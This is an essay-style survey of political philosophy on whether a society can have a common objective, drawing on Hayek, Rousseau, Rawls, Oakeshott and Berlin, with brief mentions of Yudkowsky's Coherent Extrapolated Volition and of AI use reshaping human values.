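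People may discover a collective aim only after living with the results of a policy adopted for another reason. Suppose a town council closes its main street to cars to help the shops. After two years, the shops are doing no better, but children now play in the street and old people sit there in the evening. The council keeps the street closed and says its aim is to give people a place to meet. The residents may have had no view about evenings in the street until they had spent some there. Sometimes, though, the new aim is just an excuse for a failed policy, since an official who can choose her aim after seeing the results can never be shown to have failed.

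They may have always wanted such a place and only learned how to get it, or the experience may have given them a new interest. The first description is plausible for someone who discovers that she likes olives, but less so for a man who joins a choir to meet people and ends up caring mostly about Bach. Lindblom's argument doesn't depend on which description is right, because either way the town could not have written down a complete ranking before it closed the street.

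### Institutions and the people who judge them

Institutions can change what people want as well as help them discover it. In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), the economist Samuel Bowles argued that markets and other economic institutions influence people's values and tastes, not just the goods they can get. He drew on evidence that parents who make their own decisions at work put more value on independence in their children. Economists had usually taken people's preferences as given and asked which institutions satisfied them best. If institutions help produce those preferences, economists who use this method can end up recommending the institutions that already exist.

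It is hard to tell a change in what people want from a change in their incentives. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled in those six centres and stayed high after the fine was abolished. Perhaps parents had seen punctuality as a courtesy and came to see it as something they could pay to avoid. But they may only have learned that the penalty for lateness would never be worse than a small fine.

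The division of Germany provides better evidence, because a border that few people chose put similar populations under very different institutions for about forty years. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln reported in 2007 that after reunification, East Germans wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did. The difference was larger among older people, who had lived longer under communism. It was shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would take one or two generations to disappear.

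Institutions are hard to judge when they change what people want. Suppose a country must choose between state and private pensions, and its citizens are evenly divided. Suppose also that people grow attached to whichever system they live under, so that after thirty years 65% of them prefer it. Whichever system the country chooses, a referendum thirty years later would endorse the choice, and the government could truthfully say that it had given the people what they wanted.

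Laws can have this effect too, though they can also harden opposition. American acceptance of same-sex relationships rose from 49.3% in 2014 to 58.3% in 2018, and the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage came between the two surveys. Kranjac and Wagmiller don't claim that the decision caused the rise, which had begun long before. They cite research in which people became more accepting after their own states legalised same-sex marriage, but also a study that found some hardening of attitudes where the change came from the federal courts.

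*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) raises the same problem about artificial intelligence. Developers try to make AI systems act in line with human values, but widespread use of these systems may gradually change those values, for instance by making people more willing to let machines decide. A system could then come to match its users' wishes because using it had changed what they wanted.

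Influence of this kind isn't always a reason to distrust what people want. Adults who are glad that school taught them to read have not been manipulated. We can ask whether people would still approve of an institution if they knew how it had shaped them, and whether they had a real chance to see alternatives. A ministry of propaganda fails this test and most schools pass, but both pension systems in the invented country could pass it too.

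### What everyone would want after full reflection

If people's present aims depend on their ignorance, their upbringing and when they are surveyed, one might look for the society's true objective in what its members would agree on after thinking everything through. The idea is attractive because we already judge what individuals want this way. For example, someone who reaches for a glass of petrol, believing it is gin, doesn't really want to drink the petrol.

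In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, asked what goal people could safely give a machine far more intelligent than themselves. He didn't want its programmers to give it their own values, because he thought any generation that did so would make its mistakes permanent. Instead, he proposed that the machine work out what humanity as a whole would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It should act only where these wishes converged, and it should need less agreement to refrain from something than to do it.

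Predicting what people would want after reflection avoids several of the problems with manifestos, because the prediction can allow for new information, aims that people find along the way, and words whose meaning they have yet to work out. There is also some evidence that reflection can lead people to agree. Slavery once had learned defenders in many countries and now has almost none. Americans in both older and younger cohorts became more accepting of gay people after 1991, including many whose views were already settled. But people whose views change in the same direction may be responding to the same television programmes rather than to the same reasons.

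People have to consider questions in some order, and what they would want after full reflection may depend on that order. In the windfall country, a majority favored schools after debating when each use of the money would help people, but a majority favored pensions after debating how easily a later parliament could take the money back. Fully reflective citizens would consider both questions, but which one they judged more important might depend on which they had considered first. The philosopher David Sobel raised a similar problem in 1994 about a person who tries to choose between lives by learning what each is like. She has to learn about them one after another, and having known the life of a soldier may change how she sees the life of a monk.

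Yudkowsky could reply that the machine should examine many possible orders of reflection and act only on wishes that survive in nearly all of them. This safeguard is reasonable, but it narrows the objective. Hardly anyone would want children to starve, whatever order they reflected in. But the choice between schools and pensions might vary with the order, and the machine would then find no common wish to act on.

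Even if each person's reflection had only one possible result, different people might reach different results. Ivo might realise that his impatience was a mistake. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it irrational to care less about a benefit just because it comes later. If he was right, Ivo would become as patient as Pia, and they would stop reversing their plans. But Bea's taste for bread and Milo's for milk don't rest on any error. Harsanyi and Rawls each spent decades thinking about how to weigh one person's gains against another's. They answered each other's arguments but never agreed. Two more centuries of thought might have changed that, but we have no particular reason to expect it.

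If people's rankings still differ after reflection, anyone who wants a complete objective has to combine those rankings with a rule, and again faces Arrow's conditions and the choice of weights. They also have to decide whose reflections to count. East and West Germans in 1989 might have still disagreed however long they reflected, and requiring them first to have "grown up further together" would replace both groups with people who never existed.

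An idealised will may still be a good standard for criticism. If most citizens support a policy only because they believe something false about crime figures, we have reason to doubt that they want it. That doubt rests on a particular mistake, which anyone can check. But if the finance minister announced that all nine million citizens would favour pensions after full reflection, the savers could answer that they had reflected and still wanted the reserve fund, and she could not show that they had not reflected enough.

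## Whether a society should have a common objective

Because of the savers' answer, the finance minister cannot prove that her country has a common objective. The country might still be better off if it acquired one. A firm without a business plan often needs one, and some philosophers have thought that a society without a common objective needs one too.

### Rousseau's general will

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people can govern itself only by following its general will, which aims at the common good. He distinguished the general will from the sum of private wills, in which each person considers only their own interest.

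Suppose a marsh spreads fever in a town of 1,000 households. Draining it would cost 50 per household, and each household would value the result at 80, so each would gain 30 if everyone paid. But a household does even better if the other 999 pay and it doesn't, because its own 50 would drain only a thousandth of the marsh, which is worth 0.08 to it. Each householder therefore privately wants an exemption, even though as a citizen voting on a tax that applies to everybody, he wants the marsh drained.

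Rousseau says that if we remove from the private wills the pluses and minuses that cancel out, the general will remains. In this town, the wishes for exemption cancel out, because no law could exempt everyone and still drain the marsh. The householders are left with a common wish to drain it.

Rousseau says that when an assembly votes on a law, citizens are being asked whether the proposal conforms to the general will, not whether they like it. A citizen who loses should conclude that he was mistaken. This strange claim makes some sense if votes are judgements about a fact, as when engineers vote on whether a bridge is safe. Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three voters is right about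 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. A citizen outvoted by 100 such voters therefore has good reason to think he may be wrong.

The theorem also works in reverse: if each of the 101 voters has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. It also assumes that voters judge independently, which they don't if they all read the same newspaper. Most importantly, the question must have an answer that is right for everyone, as the question about the marsh does. In the windfall country, the parents may agree with the savers about what a reserve fund would do and still prefer schools, so being outvoted doesn't show that they were wrong.

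Rousseau knew that his theory best suited small states without great inequality. He feared factions because their members vote for the good of the faction. In *Rawls's political ontology*, Pettit (2005) places him in a tradition that goes back to fourteenth-century lawyers who treated a people as a corporation, and argues that the idea lost its plausibility as states grew and more people became citizens. Rousseau also held that the community may compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will, and that doing so forces him to be free. A government that has misjudged the common good could therefore believe that it is freeing the people it coerces.

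### One price for a year of life

Utilitarians think a society should have a single objective, which is to maximize its members' total welfare. Harsanyi's theorem gives them a formal argument for a weighted sum of utilities. They also have a more practical argument, which doesn't depend on lotteries.

Suppose the transport ministry will spend up to 80,000 on road safety to save one year of life, while the health ministry turns down treatments that would save a year for 20,000. Moving 8 million from roads to hospitals would lose 100 years of life on the roads and gain 400 in the hospitals. Probably no minister decided that a year lost in a crash was worth four lost to disease, but people died because the ministries set their budgets separately.

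Ministers might be able to defend the difference, perhaps because citizens care more about sudden deaths or think the state is more responsible for deaths on its own roads. But without a common price, nobody would have noticed the difference.

This argument for consistency is strong when two ministries are buying the same thing, but weaker when the goods are less alike. For example, a country can put one price on a year of life without deciding how many years of life it would give up for an independent court.

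### Wars, epidemics and the climate

In some emergencies, people achieve very little unless they act towards the same end. When each person with a disease infects three others, halving everyone's contacts still leaves each patient infecting 1.5 people, and the epidemic keeps growing. It shrinks only if people cut their contacts by more than two thirds, so that each patient infects fewer than one other person. Because half the effort doesn't produce half the result, citizens have good reason to want a common target.

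Climate change poses the same problem as the marsh, but it involves billions of households and there is no assembly to decide for them all. A family that gives up its car bears the whole burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Even a large country that cuts its emissions gets only part of the benefit, which is why governments negotiate joint targets.

These cases show that people sometimes need a common aim, but not that they need a common ranking of everything. In 2020 nearly all European governments wanted to slow the spread of the coronavirus, but most closed their primary schools that spring while Sweden kept its open. Agreeing that infections were bad didn't settle how much schooling to give up to prevent them.

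Even in war, people who share an objective can disagree about how to weigh it against other aims. Hayek, who opposes common objectives in peacetime, treats war as an exception because a general has one supreme goal and needn't balance independent aims against one another. But before the Normandy landings in 1944, Allied commanders wanted to bomb the French railways, which would kill French civilians. Churchill and Roosevelt both wanted to win the war, but Churchill wanted to limit the civilian deaths to 10,000, while Roosevelt left the decision to the commanders.

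### Hayek's argument against a single plan

The best-known case against giving a society one objective is by the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek (1944), in *The Road to Serfdom*. He was writing in wartime Britain, where many reformers hoped to go on organising the economy centrally after the war. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who directs a whole economy by a single plan must choose between the competing needs of millions of people. "The general welfare" is too vague to settle such choices, so the planner needs a complete scale of values in which every need has its place.
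2. No such scale exists. People's shared moral code leaves most of these choices open, since in a free society they have never had to agree on them.
3. A parliament can't create the scale by voting.
4. The planners therefore have to impose their own scale on everyone else.
5. They can do this across a whole economy only with something like dictatorial power.

Hayek compares people who agree to have a plan without agreeing on its aims to travellers who commit to a journey before choosing a destination. Suppose a country consists of three million older citizens, three million parents and three million savers. Each group wants a national plan built around its own priorities, but would rather have no plan than another group's. All nine million citizens favour planning, yet each plan is opposed by six million of them. Parliament could vote on a plan clause by clause, but the clauses might not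 fit together. A majority might approve a steel mill and reject the power station it needs. So parliament hands the matter to experts, who use their own ranking of needs because they can't find an agreed one.

Hayek's argument is strongest against an economy in which the state owns everything. Officials there have to decide how much timber goes into cots and how much into coffins, and they can't settle that by referendum. The philosopher Jeremy Shearmur pointed out in 1996 that the argument is weaker against more limited government intervention. *Hayek's Political Argument against Socialism*, a column from the Mises Institute, which campaigns for free markets, concedes that Shearmur has a point. A majority can vote for state pensions or safety rules without ranking all human needs. Hayek himself accepted a good deal of government activity of this kind.

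He did think there was a limit. He says that German public authorities controlled the use of 53% of national income in 1928, and so indirectly controlled almost everything. But public spending in France has exceeded half of national output for about thirty years, and French voters regularly vote out their governments. Much of the money goes on pensions and benefits, which the recipients spend as they like, so how a state spends seems to matter more than how much it spends.

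The claim that no complete scale of values exists is better founded. Hayek argues that even a saint can know about and care about only a tiny fraction of other people's needs, so the claim doesn't depend on people being selfish. It also allows for some values being objectively correct. As the Mises Institute column notes, Hayek needs only the claim that people can't readily grasp a set of values complete enough to settle their disputes. But a planner may not need a complete scale, because she could compare a few plans that differ slightly from the present one, as Lindblom's official does. She would still be choosing for other people, but would have far fewer choices to make.

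The step to dictatorship is the weakest in Hayek's argument. Britain's Labour government nationalised coal, railways and steel after the war, kept food rationing, and left office peacefully when it lost the election of 1951. Hayek could answer that this was far from a plan for the whole economy, but then his argument would not apply to what most socialist parties in democracies have done.

Hayek doesn't object to common aims as such. He accepts what he calls social ends, where many individuals happen to have the same end, and he thinks people agree most easily on things they can use for different purposes. A pilgrim and a brewer can both vote for a road without agreeing on what it is for, just as people can sign a vaguely worded manifesto without agreeing on what it means. Hayek would therefore accept the townspeople draining their marsh, provided that they didn't then extend the drainage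 committee's authority to unrelated matters such as running the bakeries.

### Rules without a purpose

Hayek's alternative to planning is a state that fixes general rules in advance and lets people pursue their own ends within them. The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott developed a similar idea in *On Human Conduct* (1975), which contrasts two kinds of association. In an enterprise association, such as a firm or an expedition, people pursue a common purpose. In a civil association, they only recognise the authority of the same rules. A law against arson, for example, lets people light fires for any purpose, so long as they don't burn down buildings. Similarly, speakers of a language share its grammar but use it to say different things.

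Oakeshott thought the difference was important because a state is compulsory. A climber who loses interest in the summit can leave the expedition, but a citizen of a state with a purpose has to work for that purpose whether or not he believes in it. Officials will also tend to treat him as a resource for achieving it. Oakeshott thought modern European states were an uneasy mixture of the two kinds of association, and he didn't claim that any real state was a pure civil association.

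One objection is that rules always help some ends more than others. A law that lets landowners fence their fields applies to everyone equally, but it suits people who want to sell wheat and ruins those who graze sheep on the common. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka points out that a state can do without an official church but not without an official language, since its courts and schools have to use one. This makes it harder for people to pass on a minority language than the official one.

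A defender of neutral rules can reply that the rules need to be neutral only in their aim, not in their effects. Parliament didn't adopt the majority's language in order to destroy the other one. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't help lawmakers choose between two rules. A speed limit leaves drivers free to go wherever they like, but to choose between 30 and 50 kilometres an hour, parliament must decide how many minutes of other people's time to give up to prevent a death. Its members are then weighing some people's purposes against other people's lives, which goes beyond setting the conditions under which people pursue their own purposes.

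### Rawls on what citizens share

Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, first published in 1993, begins from the fact that people who live under free institutions come to hold conflicting religious and moral views. He didn't expect this to pass. In a line that *Political Liberalisms* (1994) quotes, he calls such diversity "a permanent feature of the public culture of democracy". A church can devote itself to salvation because people who don't want to be saved can stay away. But we enter our society, as Rawls puts it, only by birth and leave it only by death, and its laws bind everyone. (He sets emigration aside, since few people can easily abandon their country and language.)

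Rawls concludes that a democratic society is neither a community, whose members share a religion or philosophy of life, nor an association like a university, and that it has no final ends of the kind that persons and associations have. He accepts that a constitution's preamble may mention aims such as justice or the common defence, but he thinks citizens must be able to defend these aims to one another without assuming that one religion or philosophy is true.

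*Public Association as a Domain of Public Reason* disputes this. Many Catholics never chose to join their church either, because they were baptised as infants, and members of clubs and trade unions often argue about aims. The paper argues that if these groups are still associations, citizens who share a commitment to fair institutions could form one too. The baptism example is a good reply to the point about birth, but an adult can leave the Catholic Church and keep his house, his job and his vote. The paper accepts that citizens lack this freedom but denies that it matters, though it surely matters to a citizen whom the state is forcing to serve an aim he rejects.

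Ostner (2007), in *An Associational Model of Society Implicit to John Rawls's Theory of Justice*, argues that Rawls relies on a common purpose without intending to. Rawls's difference principle allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off members of society. Ostner thinks this is reasonable only for people who already see themselves as partners with a common interest. Rawls describes society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage, but he adds that its members' interests also conflict, because each would like a larger share of what they produce. Two people who run a market stall together can want to divide the takings fairly without agreeing on what to spend them on.

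Still, Rawls accepts that citizens of a just society share one very important political aim, which is to support just institutions and give one another justice. That aim is compatible with his denial of final ends because a Catholic and an atheist can both hold it, for different reasons. He had not found actual citizens agreeing to it, however. *A Theory of Justice* describes people choosing the principles of their society "in one joint act", but that choice is hypothetical.

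### One person's loss and another's gain

Rawls's best-known objection to utilitarianism is that it doesn't take seriously the distinction between persons. Someone who has a painful filling at thirty may be glad of the tooth at sixty, so the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. If a policy lowers Ana's welfare by 10 units and raises Ben's by 12, the total rises by 2, but nobody is 2 units better off. Rawls thinks utilitarians take a rule that is sensible for one person's life and apply it to a society, as if all the citizens' desires belonged to one impartial spectator, who only had to satisfy as many as possible.

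This is doubtful as a description of what utilitarians believe about society. The utilitarian lawyer John Austin, whom Pettit quotes, said that we can speak of a people as a single subject "only by figment". A utilitarian can reply that she adds up Ana's and Ben's gains and losses because both people count, not because she has mistaken them for one person. Derek Parfit challenged the comparison differently, arguing that the connections between a person's earlier and later selves are weaker than we suppose, which makes the contrast between one life and several less sharp.

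Rawls's point has more force as an objection to what utilitarians recommend. Ana can reasonably ask why Ben's gain should console her. But her question can't rule out every policy under which someone loses, because almost every policy has losers. A surgeon who becomes poorer under the difference principle might ask the same thing. Rawls's point is better understood as a demand for a justification that Ana could accept than as a ban on trading one person's good against another's.

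### Between one agent and a crowd

If society isn't a single agent with one set of desires, it may seem to be only a collection of individuals. Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, took roughly that view. He imagined ten or so Robinson Crusoes on separate islands, each living by his own work, and asked why cooperating should give them new claims on one another's wealth. They could make contracts, but he saw no reason for anything else to change.

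Rawls thought that cooperation made a great difference, because people who produce things together need principles for dividing them. Pettit infers that Rawls had in mind a third kind of group, which Pettit calls a civicity. By arguing about what their government should do, its members learn which considerations everyone will accept as relevant. For example, one citizen might defend a public health service because it protects the poor from severe hardship, and another might oppose the service but admit that protecting the poor is a good reason for it. The government then has to justify its decisions, or at least its procedure for making them, by appealing to these shared considerations.

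On Pettit's reading, Rawls leaves the people with more than private purposes but less than a group agent's agreed judgements. They share a list of reasons that count, but different citizens weigh them differently. In the windfall example, everyone might accept that the needs of the old, the education of children and protection against bad years are good reasons for spending money. The minister couldn't spend the 10 billion on a palace for herself, but she also couldn't work out the right use from the list, because it doesn't include how much weight each reason should get.

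Rawls never uses the word "civicity", and Pettit presents the concept as an interpretation of ideas Rawls left implicit. Pettit is less hopeful than Rawls that citizens could develop their shared reasons into a single conception of justice. But civicity is quite convincing as a description of how democracies argue, and it explains how a society can have public standards without an objective.

### What a bill of rights does

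People can also agree on what their government must never do. Such a constraint differs from an objective, which the government tries to achieve as far as possible. Suppose that a government has three plans:

| Plan | Extra income per person | Newspapers the state closes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 2 |
| B | 250 | 0 |
| C | 150 | 0 |

If the government treats a free press as part of its objective, it will deduct points from a plan's score for each newspaper closed. If it deducts 100 per closure, plan A's two closures lower its score from 500 to 300, which still beats plan B's 250. At 200 per closure, plan A scores 100 and plan B wins, but enough extra income would still justify closing newspapers. If the constitution forbids closures, the government cannot choose plan A, however much it would earn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that liberal conceptions of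 justice, as Rawls understands them, give basic rights this kind of priority over aims such as greater national wealth.

Giving infinite weight to the silencing of newspapers wouldn't turn the objective into a constraint. Suppose that a mob will burn down three newspapers unless the state closes the one that has enraged it. A government that wants as few newspapers as possible to be silenced, whatever the financial cost, should close it, because one is fewer than three. A government under a constraint against silencing newspapers has to leave that newspaper open, send the police to protect all the newspapers, and accept that it might fail. Nozick thought that rights are constraints, which limit what we may do to a person rather than setting a total for us to minimise. His critics ask why, if silencing newspapers is so bad, it should be wrong to silence one to prevent three from being silenced.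 The best answer is probably that a government allowed to silence people whenever it predicts a greater harm will predict greater harms too often.

Bills of rights contain both limits and aims. The European Convention on Human Rights bans torture without exception, but it allows restrictions on free expression that are "necessary in a democratic society", so judges have to weigh speech against other goods. The South African constitution gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing, but this right is closer to an aim than to a limit, because the state must achieve it progressively, within its available resources.

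People can agree on constraints more easily than on objectives, because those with different rankings can accept the same constraints. The older citizens, the parents and the savers might all forbid the government to close newspapers or steal the windfall, but they would still have to decide how to spend it. Some constraints are impossible to obey perfectly. A country that forbade its courts ever to convict an innocent person would have to stop holding trials, so citizens must decide how much risk of wrongful conviction to accept.

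### Berlin's plural values

Hayek's planner lacks a scale of values that everyone shares. According to Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, she would have difficulty even if she consulted only her own values. In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he argued that liberty, equality, justice, mercy and other ultimate values are all genuine, that they can conflict, and that no single scale measures them all. More knowledge wouldn't remove the conflicts. A judge who shows mercy to a thief may give up some justice, and that is a real loss.

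The philosopher Joseph Raz suggested a test for values that can't be ranked against each other. Suppose a town can afford either a clinic or a concert hall, and a councillor thinks carefully and finds neither better. If they were equal, a slight improvement to one would make it the better choice. But when the architect adds twenty seats to the concert hall, the councillor still doesn't find it better than the clinic. So it seems that neither was better and that they weren't equal either.

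The test isn't decisive, because ignorance can produce the same result. Someone who can't tell which of two large jars holds more beans still won't be able to tell after we add a bean to one of them, although one jar may well hold more. Perhaps the councillor is in the same position, and a wiser person would see that the clinic is better. But we know what it means for one jar to hold more beans and how to check, whereas nobody has explained what we would count to compare a cured infection with a Schubert quintet.

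If Berlin is right, no complete ranking of values is uniquely correct, so a society that adopts one is making a choice, and another society could choose differently without making a mistake. Berlin accepted that we have to choose between values and can often give good reasons for a particular choice. He objected to the belief that all good things must fit together in one final pattern, because people who hold it may think that no sacrifice is too great to achieve that pattern.

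Berlin took the conflict of values as a reason to leave people free to choose between them. But if no scale ranks liberty against equality or order, it isn't obvious why a government should give liberty special protection. He could say that people with different ultimate values each lose less when the state lets them live by their own. This is plausible when they can live side by side, as a monk and a stockbroker can, but it doesn't help a town decide what to build when its residents want different buildings and it can afford only one.
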